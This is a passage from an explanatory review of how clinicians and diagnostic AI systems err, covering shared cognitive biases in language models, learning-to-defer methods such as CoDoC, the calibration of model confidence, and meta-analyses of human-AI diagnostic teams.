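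X is the information the models receive, and α is a small tolerance. If clinicians' judgements still vary with the outcome within the group, the clinicians have noticed something that none of the models captured. Alur and colleagues prove that if this relationship is strong enough to exceed the tolerance, a simple formula based only on the clinician's judgement will predict outcomes in that group better than any of the models.

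In a test on 500 chest X-rays, three radiologists did about as well overall as eight leading models from a public competition at detecting a partly or fully collapsed lung. But all eight models reported a collapse in the same 148 patients (29.6%), so they could not tell which of these patients had one. The radiologists could, to some extent. One correctly cleared 42.9% of the patients in this group who did not have a collapsed lung, while detecting 84.0% of those who did.

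Letting the radiologist overrule the models would have produced a net gain of only one correct answer. The percentages imply that 42 of the 148 patients had no collapse. The radiologist correctly cleared 18 of them but also cleared 17 patients who did have a collapse. Overruling the models would also have gained one correct answer with another radiologist, and lost nine with the third. The radiologists' doubts were informative enough to justify a second look, but not to settle the diagnosis.

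The study counted the majority vote of five other radiologists looking at the same X-rays as the correct answer, which may have favoured the radiologists over the models. The method also covers only the eight models chosen, so another model might have told these patients apart without a radiologist's help.

### Biases that doctors and models share

Language models can reproduce some well-known faults in human reasoning. Petrova (2025), in *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning*, describes an experiment that Jonathan Wang and Donald Redelmeier published in *NEJM AI*. They wrote ten medical scenarios, each in two versions with the same clinical facts. One version used wording or ordering likely to trigger a particular bias. GPT-4 then answered as 500 imaginary clinicians who varied in specialty and experience.

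GPT-4 showed bias in nine of the ten scenarios. It recommended lung cancer surgery in 75% of its answers when the description gave the survival rate, but in only 12% when it gave the equivalent death rate. In earlier research, the same change of wording had shifted physicians' recommendations by 34 percentage points, about half as much as GPT-4's. The order of the facts also affected GPT-4's answers. It always considered a blood clot in the lung if the case began with the patient coughing up blood, but only 26% of the time if the case began with a history of lung disease.

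Clinicians and AI can share a bias without making the same mistakes, because something has to trigger the bias in both. A clinical note could plausibly do this. A doctor who fixes on a first impression may put the facts that support it at the top, and a model that reads the note will then get the same slanted account. The model would be less exposed to that slant if it read the original test results instead.

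Doctors often neglect how rare a disease is when they interpret a positive screening test, but GPT-4 calculated the probability of disease correctly in more than 90% of its answers, whether the disease was common or rare. Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro showed a different pattern of biases. The wording of the surgery scenario did not affect it, and some of its biases were the opposite of human ones. A hospital cannot assume that a finding about one model's biases applies to another.

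Both models are now old. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether models that reason at length before answering are less biased, using 30 general scenarios and four families of models. Of six biases, only anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a first number or impression, ran in the same direction as in people. Longer reasoning did not reduce it. The scenarios were not medical, but anchoring is also a common cause of misdiagnosis, so a doctor and a current model might well share this weakness.

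### Does learning from clinicians make the errors converge?

Developers train many systems on clinicians' diagnoses, and language models learn medicine largely from what people have written, which could pass on some of clinicians' mistakes. If radiologists miss different tumours more or less at random, a system trained on thousands of their readings can learn the general pattern and become more accurate than they are. But it will tend to copy mistakes they share, such as overlooking the damage that the 1957 scale for knee arthritis leaves out.

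Besides training, errors can coincide because some inputs are harder than others, whoever is dealing with them. Amoei and colleagues point to a 1986 software engineering experiment in which programmers independently wrote 27 versions of the same program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The same effect could explain why AI and radiologists miss some of the same cancers.

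Researchers could separate the two causes by training the same system twice, once on clinicians' diagnoses and once on biopsies or later outcomes, and comparing each version's error consistency with clinicians. The existing comparisons don't do this, but Zöller and colleagues' results suggest that learning from human text did not make the models simply copy physicians, since the models agreed more with one another than with the physicians.

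Errors can also converge after training, when one party sees the other's answer. Amoei and colleagues describe a 2026 analysis of 58 cases from a randomised trial. When the model answered after the clinician, it included every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases, compared with 3% when it answered first. Clinicians can also move towards the AI's answer. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, radiologists' agreement with one another about each examination rose from 0.52 to 0.74 with the AI's help. They may have agreed more on wrong answers as well as right ones. When most of the radiologists contradicted the AI, they were right 76 times out of 86.

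Amoei and colleagues therefore want hospitals to measure the overlap in errors on their own patients before adopting a language model. Clinicians would record a diagnosis without seeing the model's answer, and the hospital would count the cases that both got wrong. They know of no published count of this kind for a language model at the hospital that planned to use it. Such an audit would need a very large sample. They suggest rejecting a model if shared errors are more than 1.2 times as common as they would be if the errors were independent. At the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

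## Can a system be built to cover clinicians' weak spots?

When a clinician and an AI make different mistakes, patients benefit only if someone follows whichever is right when the two disagree. In a method called learning to defer, software makes that choice by answering some cases itself and passing the rest to a clinician, based on the mistakes each has made in the past. Madras and colleagues introduced the method in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), and researchers have since tried it on lymph-node slides, mammograms and chest X-rays.

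### When the system should ask

For each past case, developers need the information the system would have had (such as an image), the true diagnosis, and a clinician's diagnosis. The true diagnosis has to come from a source other than that clinician. Otherwise, the clinician would appear never to be wrong, and the system would learn to pass every case to the clinician. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of using the consensus of three or more radiologists as the true diagnosis and the reading of a radiologist outside that group as the clinician's diagnosis.

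Developers then build a predictor, which estimates the diagnosis, and a rule for when to ask the clinician. The rule has to work before the clinician has said anything.

Consulting a clinician takes up their time, so developers can give it a penalty on the same scale as errors. A penalty of 0.10 means that ten consultations are as bad as one wrong diagnosis. Suppose the predictor's answer has an estimated 70% chance of being right, and clinicians are right about 95% of similar patients. Consulting a clinician scores 0.95 − 0.10 = 0.85, which beats 0.70, so the system should consult one. For another patient, the predictor's estimate is 75%, but clinicians are right only 60% of the time. Consulting a clinician now scores 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, which is less than 0.75, so the system should answer by itself.

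In general, the system should ask when

P(clinician is right | x) − c > P(system is right | x)

where x is the information the system has about the patient and c is the cost of asking.

An older method, called rejection learning, uses only the system's own confidence. If the system passed on every case where its confidence was below 80%, it would pass on both of these patients, including the one clinicians are more likely to misjudge.

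### Training on pathologists' mistakes

To build AI around clinicians' weaknesses, Wilder and colleagues train the predictor to maximise the expected result for the team:

E[ q(x) · (u(y, m(x, h)) − c) + (1 − q(x)) · u(y, m(x)) ]

Here q(x) is 1 if the system asks and 0 if it doesn't, h is the human's answer, m is the final prediction and y is the truth. The function u gives the value of a prediction, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The first half of the formula covers the cases where the system asks, and the second half covers the rest. Ordinary training optimizes only the second half.

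The researchers compared two ways of training. In fixed training, the predictor first learns to be as accurate as possible on its own, and developers then design a rule for when to ask a human, based on the finished predictor. In joint training, the predictor and the rule learn together, so the predictor can be less accurate on cases that will go to the human. The researchers tried both ways with two designs, one of which learns directly when to ask. The other estimates how likely each possible human answer is and how much it would improve the final decision, and asks the human when the average improvement outweighs the burden of asking.

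The medical test used 127 slides of lymph-node tissue from women with a history of breast cancer, and the task was to say whether the cancer had spread. An expert pathologist with unlimited time supplied the true answers. The human answers came from a panel of pathologists who read the slides under realistic time pressure and made some mistakes. The predictor used features such as the size of the largest suspicious area.

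Over 68% of the pathologists' errors fell in a region that held only 10% of the cases and could be defined using just two features. The predictor's error rate in this region was 0.29 with fixed training and zero with joint training. But the jointly trained predictor made more mistakes in another region, where the pathologists were almost perfect. Overall, joint training reduced the total loss, which combines errors with a penalty for asking a pathologist, by about 2%.

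The improvement from 0.29 to zero amounts to only about four slides, because 10% of 127 slides is about 13. The researchers also found the region by searching for places where the pathologists had done badly, so the pattern would probably be less clear on new slides. Several of the differences between fixed and joint training were not statistically significant. Still, the test used real pathologists' answers, and it shows the trade-off involved in joint training.

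### What happens with a stronger model

The size of the gain depended on how capable the predictor was. The table shows how much joint training reduced total loss on average for the design that estimates the value of asking. Wilder and colleagues also ran the test on galaxy photographs that volunteers had sorted by type.

| Predictor | Galaxies | Lymph nodes | Lymph nodes, with a missed cancer counted double |
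|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 38.9% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
| Two layers, 20 units | not reported | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Two layers, 50 units | 9.0% | 0.03% | 1.7% |

A small network cannot fit every case, so it matters a great deal which ones it fits. This matters less for a larger network, which can fit more of them. On the lymph nodes, the benefit had almost vanished once the network had 50 units, which is tiny by current standards. It partly returned when the researchers counted a missed cancer as twice as bad as a false alarm, because avoiding some errors again meant accepting others.

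That raises the question of whether a modern model needs to know anything about clinicians' mistakes while it is learning. Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, give a mathematical answer. They measure a model's flexibility by its VC dimension, which describes how complicated a pattern it can fit. If d₁ is the VC dimension of the predictor and d₂ that of the rule for asking, then the most that separate training can lose compared with joint training, Δ, satisfies

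1 / (d₁ + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d₂ / d₁

for the best choice of model types with those dimensions. With a very simple predictor whose dimension is 9, there is always some set of patients and some clinician for which separate training costs at least 10 percentage points of accuracy. If the predictor's dimension is 1,000 and the rule's is 10, the loss need never exceed one point.

A developer with a strong model can usually train it to be as accurate as possible, then add a rule for when to ask the clinician. This applies only to how the model is trained, and Charusaie and colleagues point out that even a strong model may need the clinician's help.

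Separate training can also use more of a hospital's data. Hospitals know the outcomes of many cases, but they have independent answers from the clinician who will work with the system for only a few of them. The predictor can learn from all the cases, and only the rule for when to ask the clinician needs those answers. In tests on everyday pictures with a simulated expert, separate training did better when the expert had labelled only a small share of the pictures.

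Joint training may still be worthwhile for a rare disease. A large model would memorise the few hundred patients available, so developers have to use a smaller one that cannot get everything right.

### One model with an extra answer

*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) presents a simple way to train the predictor and the rule for when to defer together. The method adds "ask the clinician" as one more possible answer, so a network that distinguishes ten diseases gets an eleventh output and defers whenever that output is the highest.

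For each training case, the loss is

−log p(true diagnosis) − [1 if the clinician was right, otherwise 0] × log p(ask)

where p is the share that the network gives to each output. Every case pushes the network towards the true diagnosis, and cases the clinician got right also push it towards asking. With enough data and a flexible enough network, each diagnosis ends up with a share proportional to its probability, and "ask" with a share proportional to the clinician's chance of being right. For the first patient in the earlier example, whom clinicians judge correctly 95% of the time, the network would give 0.36 to its preferred diagnosis and 0.49 to asking. For the second, it would give 0.47 to the diagnosis and 0.38 to asking. Leaving aside the cost of asking, it therefore makes the right choice for both.

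Mozannar and Sontag use an invented example to show how training the predictor alone can go wrong. Patients belong to two groups, and the clinician is perfect on the larger one. A simple predictor trained alone tries to fit both groups and fits neither. If it were trained together with the rule for when to ask the clinician, it could ignore the larger group and get the smaller one right. Their test on chest X-rays used simulated experts, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would complement real radiologists.

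The method's guarantee also assumes a fully flexible model. With simple models, finding a good pair can be extremely hard. Suppose the predictor and the rule are both linear, meaning that each adds up weighted facts about the patient and compares the total with a cut-off. Without deferral, a computer can quickly find a perfect linear predictor if one exists. With deferral, Mozannar and colleagues proved that even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm can be relied on to find a pair that is even slightly better than a coin toss. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problem, are different, as most computer scientists believe.

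This is a worst-case result, and some methods get closer to the optimum than others. In one simulation with 1,000 training cases, the best possible pair had an error rate of 7.5%. An exhaustive method based on integer programming reached 11.2%, but it becomes too slow on large datasets. Mozannar and colleagues' new loss function reached 17.8%, and the best earlier method, Mozannar and Sontag's, reached 21.4%. On real data, including chest X-rays with radiologists' own labels, the new loss function performed about as well as the best existing method. A deferral system may therefore perform poorly because training failed to find a good division of labour, even though one existed.

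### Adding deferral to a finished product

Hospitals usually buy their AI and cannot retrain it. CoDoC (Complementarity-driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), built by researchers at Google and DeepMind, can be used without changing the AI. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes how it works.

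CoDoC uses three pieces of information from each past case, none of them an image: the AI's confidence score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the true diagnosis. It then works out whether the AI or the clinicians did better in each range of scores. It might learn, for example, to accept the AI's "no cancer" below 0.2 and its "cancer" above 0.9, and to refer everything in between to a clinician. A hospital can set how much weight to give to sensitivity and specificity.

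The simplest way to find these limits is to try many and keep the ones that worked best on past cases. But when there are few cancers, many limits fit equally well, and some will fail on new patients. CoDoC first smooths the distribution of scores, which leaves one best set of limits. Smoothing made no difference on large datasets, but worked better with fewer than about 1,000 cases to learn from.

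The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women in England, 414 of whom were diagnosed with breast cancer within 39 months. In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a third may settle disagreements. The table compares this process with four alternatives.

| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human readings per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists, with a third if needed | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
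| One radiologist | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| AI alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| CoDoC, passing cases to the usual two radiologists | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |
| CoDoC, passing cases to one radiologist | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |

When CoDoC passed cases to the usual two radiologists, it found as many cancers as they did alone, with a third of the work for them. No radiologist would have looked at the mammograms of roughly two thirds of the women. Dvijotham and colleagues reported 25% fewer false positives, although the specificities in the table imply about 20%.

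The last row deserves more caution. Dvijotham and colleagues describe the system as more accurate than double reading for 15% of one radiologist's workload, but its sensitivity was 3.2 percentage points lower. Among 414 women with cancer, that would mean about 13 more missed cancers, alongside roughly 100 fewer false alarms. The study allowed a margin of five points, so a loss of this size could still count as "no worse".

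In a US dataset, CoDoC matched radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7% and raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9%, while more than halving the number of readings. But the test set had only about 30 cancers. It also counted only cancers that a biopsy confirmed within 120 days, which probably left out tumours the radiologist overlooked.

CoDoC did not always help. The researchers also tested it with five commercial systems that look for signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays, using data from 23,954 people in Dhaka. It raised specificity by 1.7 to 5.0 points for three of the systems but did not improve the two strongest. To find out why, the researchers gave CoDoC an unfair advantage by training it on the test cases and dividing the confidence scale into as many as ten zones for deferring to radiologists. It still gained almost nothing, because the two systems were better than the radiologists at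 essentially every level of confidence.

The radiologists might still have had something to add, because some other feature of the X-ray or the patient could have shown when to ask them. A hospital could run the same check on its own data before paying for a deferral system.

All these results come from old records. DeepMind's *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* calls the workflows hypothetical, and no radiologist in the study received a caseload that CoDoC had selected.

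### When confidence says little about accuracy

CoDoC needs a score that tracks the AI's accuracy. Language models that can read images often state their confidence as a number in the answer, which would be a convenient signal for deferral. In *Answer or Defer?*, Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested whether that number works for this purpose.

Researchers gave eight freely available models 3,888 single slices from brain MRI scans and asked whether each showed a tumour or other gross abnormality. About 1,200 slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and the rest came from healthy volunteers. On the patients' slices, no confidence threshold left any model with a set of answers that had an error rate of 5% or less. When the researchers allowed a 10% error rate, Gemma-4-12B could answer 24.4% of the slices by itself, and the other models could each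 answer at most 2.5%.

Gemma's confidence mostly reflected which answer it gave. It averaged 0.969 when the model correctly reported a tumour and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one. When the model reported no tumour, its confidence averaged 0.905 whether or not it was right. Rescaling the scores to make them lower would not help, because the threshold depends only on their order.

Another model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, was right about 84% of the healthy volunteers' scans, so it could have met a 20% error limit there without consulting a clinician. But it almost never reported a tumour, and it missed 96% of the abnormal slices from the patients. A hospital that tested deferral mainly on healthy people could choose the model that misses the most disease.

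These models are fairly small and use single slices, whereas a radiologist would have the whole scan. Larger models may estimate their own reliability more accurately, but a hospital cannot assume so. It would have to check any model's stated confidence against outcomes in the patients it plans to use the model for.

### Letting the clinician see the AI's answer

In ordinary deferral, the system either answers alone or passes the case to a clinician, who decides without the AI's help. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, add a third option, in which the system passes the case to a radiologist along with the AI's advice. They aim to show the advice only where it is likely to help.

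They used 324 chest X-rays from an experiment in which radiologists had read images with and without AI. Each X-ray came with questions about 14 findings, such as fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists 91.9%, and radiologists with AI advice 92.3%. Ordinary deferral, which chooses between the AI and an unaided radiologist, also scored 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. With the third option, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and the system passed on 38% of the questions.

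A gain of more than five points over the best single option is remarkable, but there are several reasons to wait for a replication. One is that different radiologists had read different X-rays, so the researchers pooled their answers into one imaginary reader. Pooling evens out individual mistakes, but a hospital would have to pass its cases to a real person with particular weaknesses.

A rule based only on which finding the question was about, without using the image, did as well as any other. Such a rule cannot distinguish between patients, so it amounts to a list of which findings to leave to the AI and which to give to the radiologist. If even one finding is on the radiologist's list, the radiologist has to open every X-ray, so sending the radiologist only 38% of the questions would not save 62% of the work.

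Sun and colleagues repeated the test on two larger datasets, where ordinary deferral did beat the baselines. It reached 95.0% on one and 95.3% on the other, and guidance raised these to 98.8% and 96.9%. However, nobody had recorded how radiologists would read these X-rays with AI advice, so the researchers simulated both the AI and the advised radiologist. The advised radiologist's simulated accuracy was usually between the AI's and the unaided radiologist's. This means the advised radiologist would seldom be the best of the three to ask, so it is unclear why adding this option helped so much.

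The paper claims to be the first evaluation of learning to defer on real medical images with human readings, but Wilder and colleagues used real pathologists' answers six years earlier, and CoDoC's tests used radiologists' real decisions. The paper's contribution is the third option, which seems sensible even if the true benefit is smaller than reported.

### Learning about a new clinician

A hospital must find its clinicians' weak spots before it can build a system to cover them, but clinicians have little time to answer test cases. Charusaie and colleagues propose a method for choosing which cases to ask about. It keeps track of possible explanations of where the clinician goes wrong that fit the answers so far. It then asks only about cases on which those explanations disagree, and discards any explanation that the clinician's answers contradict.

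In theory, choosing cases carefully means the clinician has to answer far fewer of them. Halving the system's remaining error takes about four times as many answers when cases are chosen at random, but only a roughly constant number of extra answers when they are chosen carefully. However, the proof assumes that one of the candidate explanations predicts the clinician's mistakes perfectly. That assumption fails if, for example, a radiologist misses a tumour because of a bad night's sleep. The researchers tested the method only on artificial data.

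Another approach is to assume that a new clinician will make mistakes similar to those of people already in the system's data. *L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) groups people by the mistakes they make and trains a separate model to work with each group. A newcomer labels around 20 examples for each category, and the software assigns them to the closest group. The model then combines the person's answer with its own instead of choosing between the two. The method excludes anyone who is more accurate than the AI on the initial examples, so it can't help the strongest clinicians.

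CoDoC's results suggest that a hospital may not always need this much detail. In the UK mammography data, CoDoC improved the sensitivity or specificity of every radiologist, including those whose readings it had not learned from. The radiologists may have had enough weaknesses in common for one rule to suit them all. When the researchers tested the AI at a US screening centre that was new to it, 40 local cases were enough to tune CoDoC to outperform both the AI and the local radiologists.

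### Deferral changes the clinician's work

Every method so far assumes that clinicians will be as accurate on the cases they receive as they were on similar cases in the past. But deferral changes the mix of cases they see. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examined three deferral methods on chest X-rays, where 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When each method passed about 10% of all cases to the radiologist, it passed on 38% to 48% of the collapsed lungs. If the condition is equally rare among new patients, it would make up about 12% to 15% of the radiologist's cases, four or five times the usual share.

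To test whether an uneven mix of cases affects people's accuracy, the researchers asked 226 online participants to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. Participants recognised 72% of the smooth galaxies when half the pictures showed smooth ones, 62% when 90% did, and 79% when 10% did. People did worse on whichever type they saw most. After giving the same answer many times in a row, they were more likely to switch wrongly to the other, perhaps because they didn't expect such a long run.

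The participants were not doctors, and the mix of cases they saw was far more extreme than in the X-ray test. Radiologists who screen for cancer tend to have the opposite problem. They more often miss what they rarely see, so a caseload with more disease might even help them. Either way, clinicians' past accuracy does not reliably predict their accuracy on deferred cases. In the first of the two worked cases, asking clinicians stops being worthwhile if their accuracy on those cases falls from 95% to below 80%.

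### Which patients go to the less reliable party

If clinicians are worse at diagnosing some groups of patients, a deferral system can either protect those patients or send them to the clinicians who are more likely to misdiagnose them. Suppose three quarters of patients are in group A and the rest are in group B. Clinicians correctly diagnose 90% of group A and 70% of group B, while AI correctly diagnoses 80% of both. Clinicians are right 85% of the time overall, so a rule based only on overall accuracy would send every patient to them. A rule based on accuracy within each group would leave group B to the AI, which would raise that group's accuracy from 70% to 80% and overall accuracy to 87.5%.

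Madras and colleagues introduced learning to defer with decision-makers' weak spots in mind. They tested it with simulated decision-makers, one highly biased and another less reliable for certain groups. With an accurate decision-maker, it balanced accuracy and fairness better than rejection learning did. But later methods, including Mozannar and Sontag's, often left fairness out. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), a review of the field, warns that a deferral system built without considering fairness may worsen existing biases.

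One remedy is to require equal error rates for all groups, a constraint that Mozannar and colleagues can add to their exhaustive method. In the example, accuracy for group B can't exceed 80%, so the groups can be made equal only by lowering group A's accuracy from 90% to 80%, which harms group A without helping anyone. A hospital might prefer to require that no group does worse than under current care.

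The system also needs a way to tell which patients clinicians misjudge. Madras and colleagues' approach relies on knowing each patient's group, which hospitals do not always record. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation*, train a separate predictor for each group, by sex, age or race. A further model sets how much weight to give each predictor and the clinician from the image alone, so the group labels are needed only in training. On several sets of medical images, this method gave a better balance of accuracy, fairness and clinicians' time than methods that handled fairness and deferral separately.

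A deferral system sometimes picks up such differences without group labels. In the UK mammography data, the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologist among women over 70. CoDoC was not given the women's ages, but it deferred more of this group's cases to the radiologist, presumably because their AI scores fell more often in the uncertain range. This recovered much of the lost specificity, though not enough to exceed the radiologist's.

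None of these remedies works if the labels used as the correct answers contain the clinicians' own bias. If a hospital trained a deferral system on grades from the 1957 scale for knee arthritis, radiologists who overlooked the source of Black patients' pain would be scored as correct. The system would learn to treat them as reliable for Black patients and keep referring those patients to them, and a check for equal error rates would not reveal the problem.

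## Do clinicians gain from an AI that errs differently?

A deferral system decides whether the software or a clinician will answer. More often, the clinician sees the AI's answer and makes the decision. If the AI and the clinician err on different patients, the clinician has a chance to catch the AI's mistakes and correct their own, but first has to work out which of the two is wrong.

### The condition for beating both

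Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, worked out what this requires for yes-or-no diagnoses. Suppose a clinician gives an answer, sees the AI's, and then gives a final answer, changing their mind only if the AI disagrees. The final answers can differ from the AI's only where the clinician overruled it. They can differ from the clinician's first answers only where the clinician switched. It follows that

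final accuracy − AI's accuracy = P(overruled rightly) − P(overruled wrongly)

final accuracy − clinician's accuracy = P(switched rightly) − P(switched wrongly)

A clinician and an AI together are more accurate than either alone exactly when the clinician is right more often than wrong both in overruling the AI and in giving way to it. If the AI alone is more accurate than the clinician alone, only the overruling needs checking, because a pair that is more accurate than the AI is then also more accurate than the clinician.

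Neither formula includes how much the clinician's and the AI's errors overlap. This overlap limits how much the pair could gain, but the actual gain depends on how clinicians settle disagreements with the AI.

### Knee scans and bowel lesions

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven studies in which clinicians gave an answer before and after seeing an AI's advice. In one of them, Italian radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with a simulated AI rather than a working product. The radiologists were right in 76% of readings before seeing the AI's advice, and the AI was right in 80%.

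The radiologists and the AI made mistakes nearly independently. Both were wrong at first in 83 of 1,548 readings, compared with about 73 expected if their errors were independent. Choosing whichever was right in every disagreement would have raised accuracy to 95%, but the radiologists' final answers were right 77% of the time. They overruled the AI correctly 202 times and incorrectly 238 times. They still did slightly better than on their own, because they changed their first answer correctly 46 times and incorrectly 21 times.

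In another study, 21 endoscopists diagnosed video clips of bowel lesions with the help of a real AI tool. The endoscopists were right 77% of the time at first, and the AI was right 73% of the time. Both were wrong in 13% of readings, about twice as many as if their errors were independent, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have given 87% accuracy, lower than in the knee study. The final answers were right 80% of the time, more often than either alone. The endoscopists rightly overruled the AI 954 times and wrongly did so 251 times. They rightly switched to its answer 827 times and wrongly did so 540 times.

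The endoscopists were much better than the radiologists at telling good advice from bad. When the endoscopists were wrong and the AI was right, they switched 77% of the time, and when they were right and the AI was wrong, they switched 36% of the time. For the radiologists, the figures were 16% and 9%. The radiologists worked with an AI whose errors were less like theirs, and they gained less from it.

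One possible reason is that a real tool tends to fail on recognisable kinds of images, so endoscopists could learn when to doubt it. A simulated AI's errors may give them no such clues. The two studies differ in many other ways, so this is only a guess.

### The dominance trap

The table gives the results of all seven studies. The last two columns show how often clinicians were right and wrong when they overruled the AI and when they switched to its answer.

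| Study | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Final answer | Overruled the AI: right / wrong | Switched to the AI's answer: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 | 46 / 21 |
| Heartbeat patterns on ECGs | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 | 71 / 12 |
| Bleeding risk on colonoscopy | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 | 376 / 75 |
| Inflammation of the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 | 184 / 61 |
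| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 | 174 / 141 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays (real AI) | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 | 38 / 5 |
| Bowel lesions on video (real AI) | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 | 827 / 540 |

Only the last three studies showed complementarity, and in all three the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians, and the pair was less accurate than the AI alone. Campagner and colleagues call this the "dominance trap". They suggest that a strong AI makes clinicians less willing to correct it, so the pair loses the benefit of the clinicians' knowledge.

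The counts support a different explanation, that clinicians intervened too often. In the four studies where the pair fell short, clinicians overruled the AI in 68% to 87% of disagreements. An AI that is more accurate than clinicians must be right in most of their disagreements, and on bleeding risk it was right in 68% of them. As with Meehl's broken legs, clinicians who overrule such an AI will be wrong more often than right unless they choose their cases well.

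Clinicians using AI did not always fall far short of the AI itself. If the radiologists in the knee study had accepted the AI's advice in 47 of the 238 readings where they wrongly rejected it, they would have outperformed it. Clinicians in the small bowel study would have needed to accept correct advice in about 20 more readings. In all seven studies, clinicians also did better with the AI than without it, so every study counts as a success if the only question is whether AI helps clinicians.

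Some of these gains may not come from the AI's advice. Clinicians sometimes changed their answer even though the AI had agreed with it, which the simple formulas rule out. A more general formula adds the mistakes shared with the AI that clinicians corrected and subtracts the shared right answers that they changed to wrong ones. In the ulcerative colitis study, such changes accounted for more than half of the improvement over clinicians alone, and a second look at the images could have been enough to prompt them. The counts should also be treated with some caution, because three of the studies list more readings than their stated numbers of clinicians and cases would produce.

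### Why confidence does not settle disagreements

Peng and colleagues (2025) showed that simple rules for settling disagreements, such as following whichever party is more confident, are not guaranteed to outperform both parties. They called this result a no-free-lunch theorem. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains that combining two parties' well-calibrated predictions cannot be relied on to beat both unless something is known about how the predictions are related. There are exceptions only under restrictive conditions.

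In an invented example, a clinician and an AI each give 500 of 1,000 patients a 60% chance of having a disease and the other 500 a 20% chance. Both are perfectly calibrated, so 300 of the patients each puts at 60% have the disease, as do 100 of those it puts at 20%. Each is right about 700 patients if it calls the 60% group ill and the 20% group healthy. They disagree about 200 patients. The rule follows the estimate further from 50%, which is 20%, so it treats all 200 as healthy.

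In one hospital, all 200 disputed patients are healthy, and the rule is right about 800 patients overall. In another, all 200 are ill, and the rule is right about only 600, fewer than either party alone. The clinician and the AI have the same record in both hospitals, so only comparing their answers for the same patients would show which hospital should use the rule.

In 2022, Donahue and colleagues asked when a person and an AI can make fewer errors together than either does alone. They assumed that the pair's error rate on each kind of case is a weighted average of their individual error rates. Under that assumption, the pair can beat both only if each is better on some kinds of cases. Suppose a clinician is wrong about 10% of routine patients and 30% of complex ones, an AI is wrong about 30% of routine patients and 10% of complex ones, and the two groups are the same size. Each is wrong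 20% of the time overall. If the pair gives 75% of the weight to whichever is better at each kind of case, its error rate falls to 15%. If it weights them equally on every case, its error rate stays at 20%.

A system designed for the patients clinicians misjudge could meet Donahue and colleagues' condition. But clinicians would still have to give the system more weight for those patients than for others, and they may not know which patients those are.

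### What pooled experiments show

The split between the seven clinical studies also appears in a much larger collection. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments covered many tasks besides medical ones, and each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the human-AI systems, the person made the final decision.

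Vaccaro and colleagues measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses a gap in standard deviations so that studies with different scores can be compared. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.23). The second result depended heavily on which was more accurate. The combination beat people alone by 0.46 when people were more accurate than the AI, but fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was more accurate.

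Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast. The AI was right 73% of the time on both, and participants came from the same pool. At recognising birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People who cannot spot fake reviews have little basis for judging the AI's answers.

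This somewhat supports building AI for clinicians' weak spots. Such a system can be less accurate than clinicians overall, which is when human-AI combinations have tended to succeed. But clinicians would use it for the patients they understand least, and might judge its advice no better than people did with the hotel reviews. Comparing overall accuracy cannot show which of these two effects matters more.

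The type of task also mattered. People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when they chose between fixed options (g = −0.27), but possibly better when they created something such as text or an image (g = 0.19, though this could be chance). Most diagnosis resembles choosing between options, while drafting a report is closer to creating something.

A more recent meta-analysis, *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025), pooled 15 studies with 498 physicians and found that using language models improved their accuracy by 0.20 standard deviations (g). Yesil Science's *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (2026) reports that an update covering 42 studies up to June 2026 found an improvement of 0.22 (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.27). If scores follow a bell curve, an improvement of 0.22 means the average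 assisted physician would do better than about 59% of unassisted ones.

The benefit therefore looks real but small. Most of the studies were preprints or used simulated cases, and the size of the benefit varied between medical fields and models. The pooled figure compares physicians with and without a language model, so it does not show whether physicians using a model did better than the model alone.

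### Trials with language models

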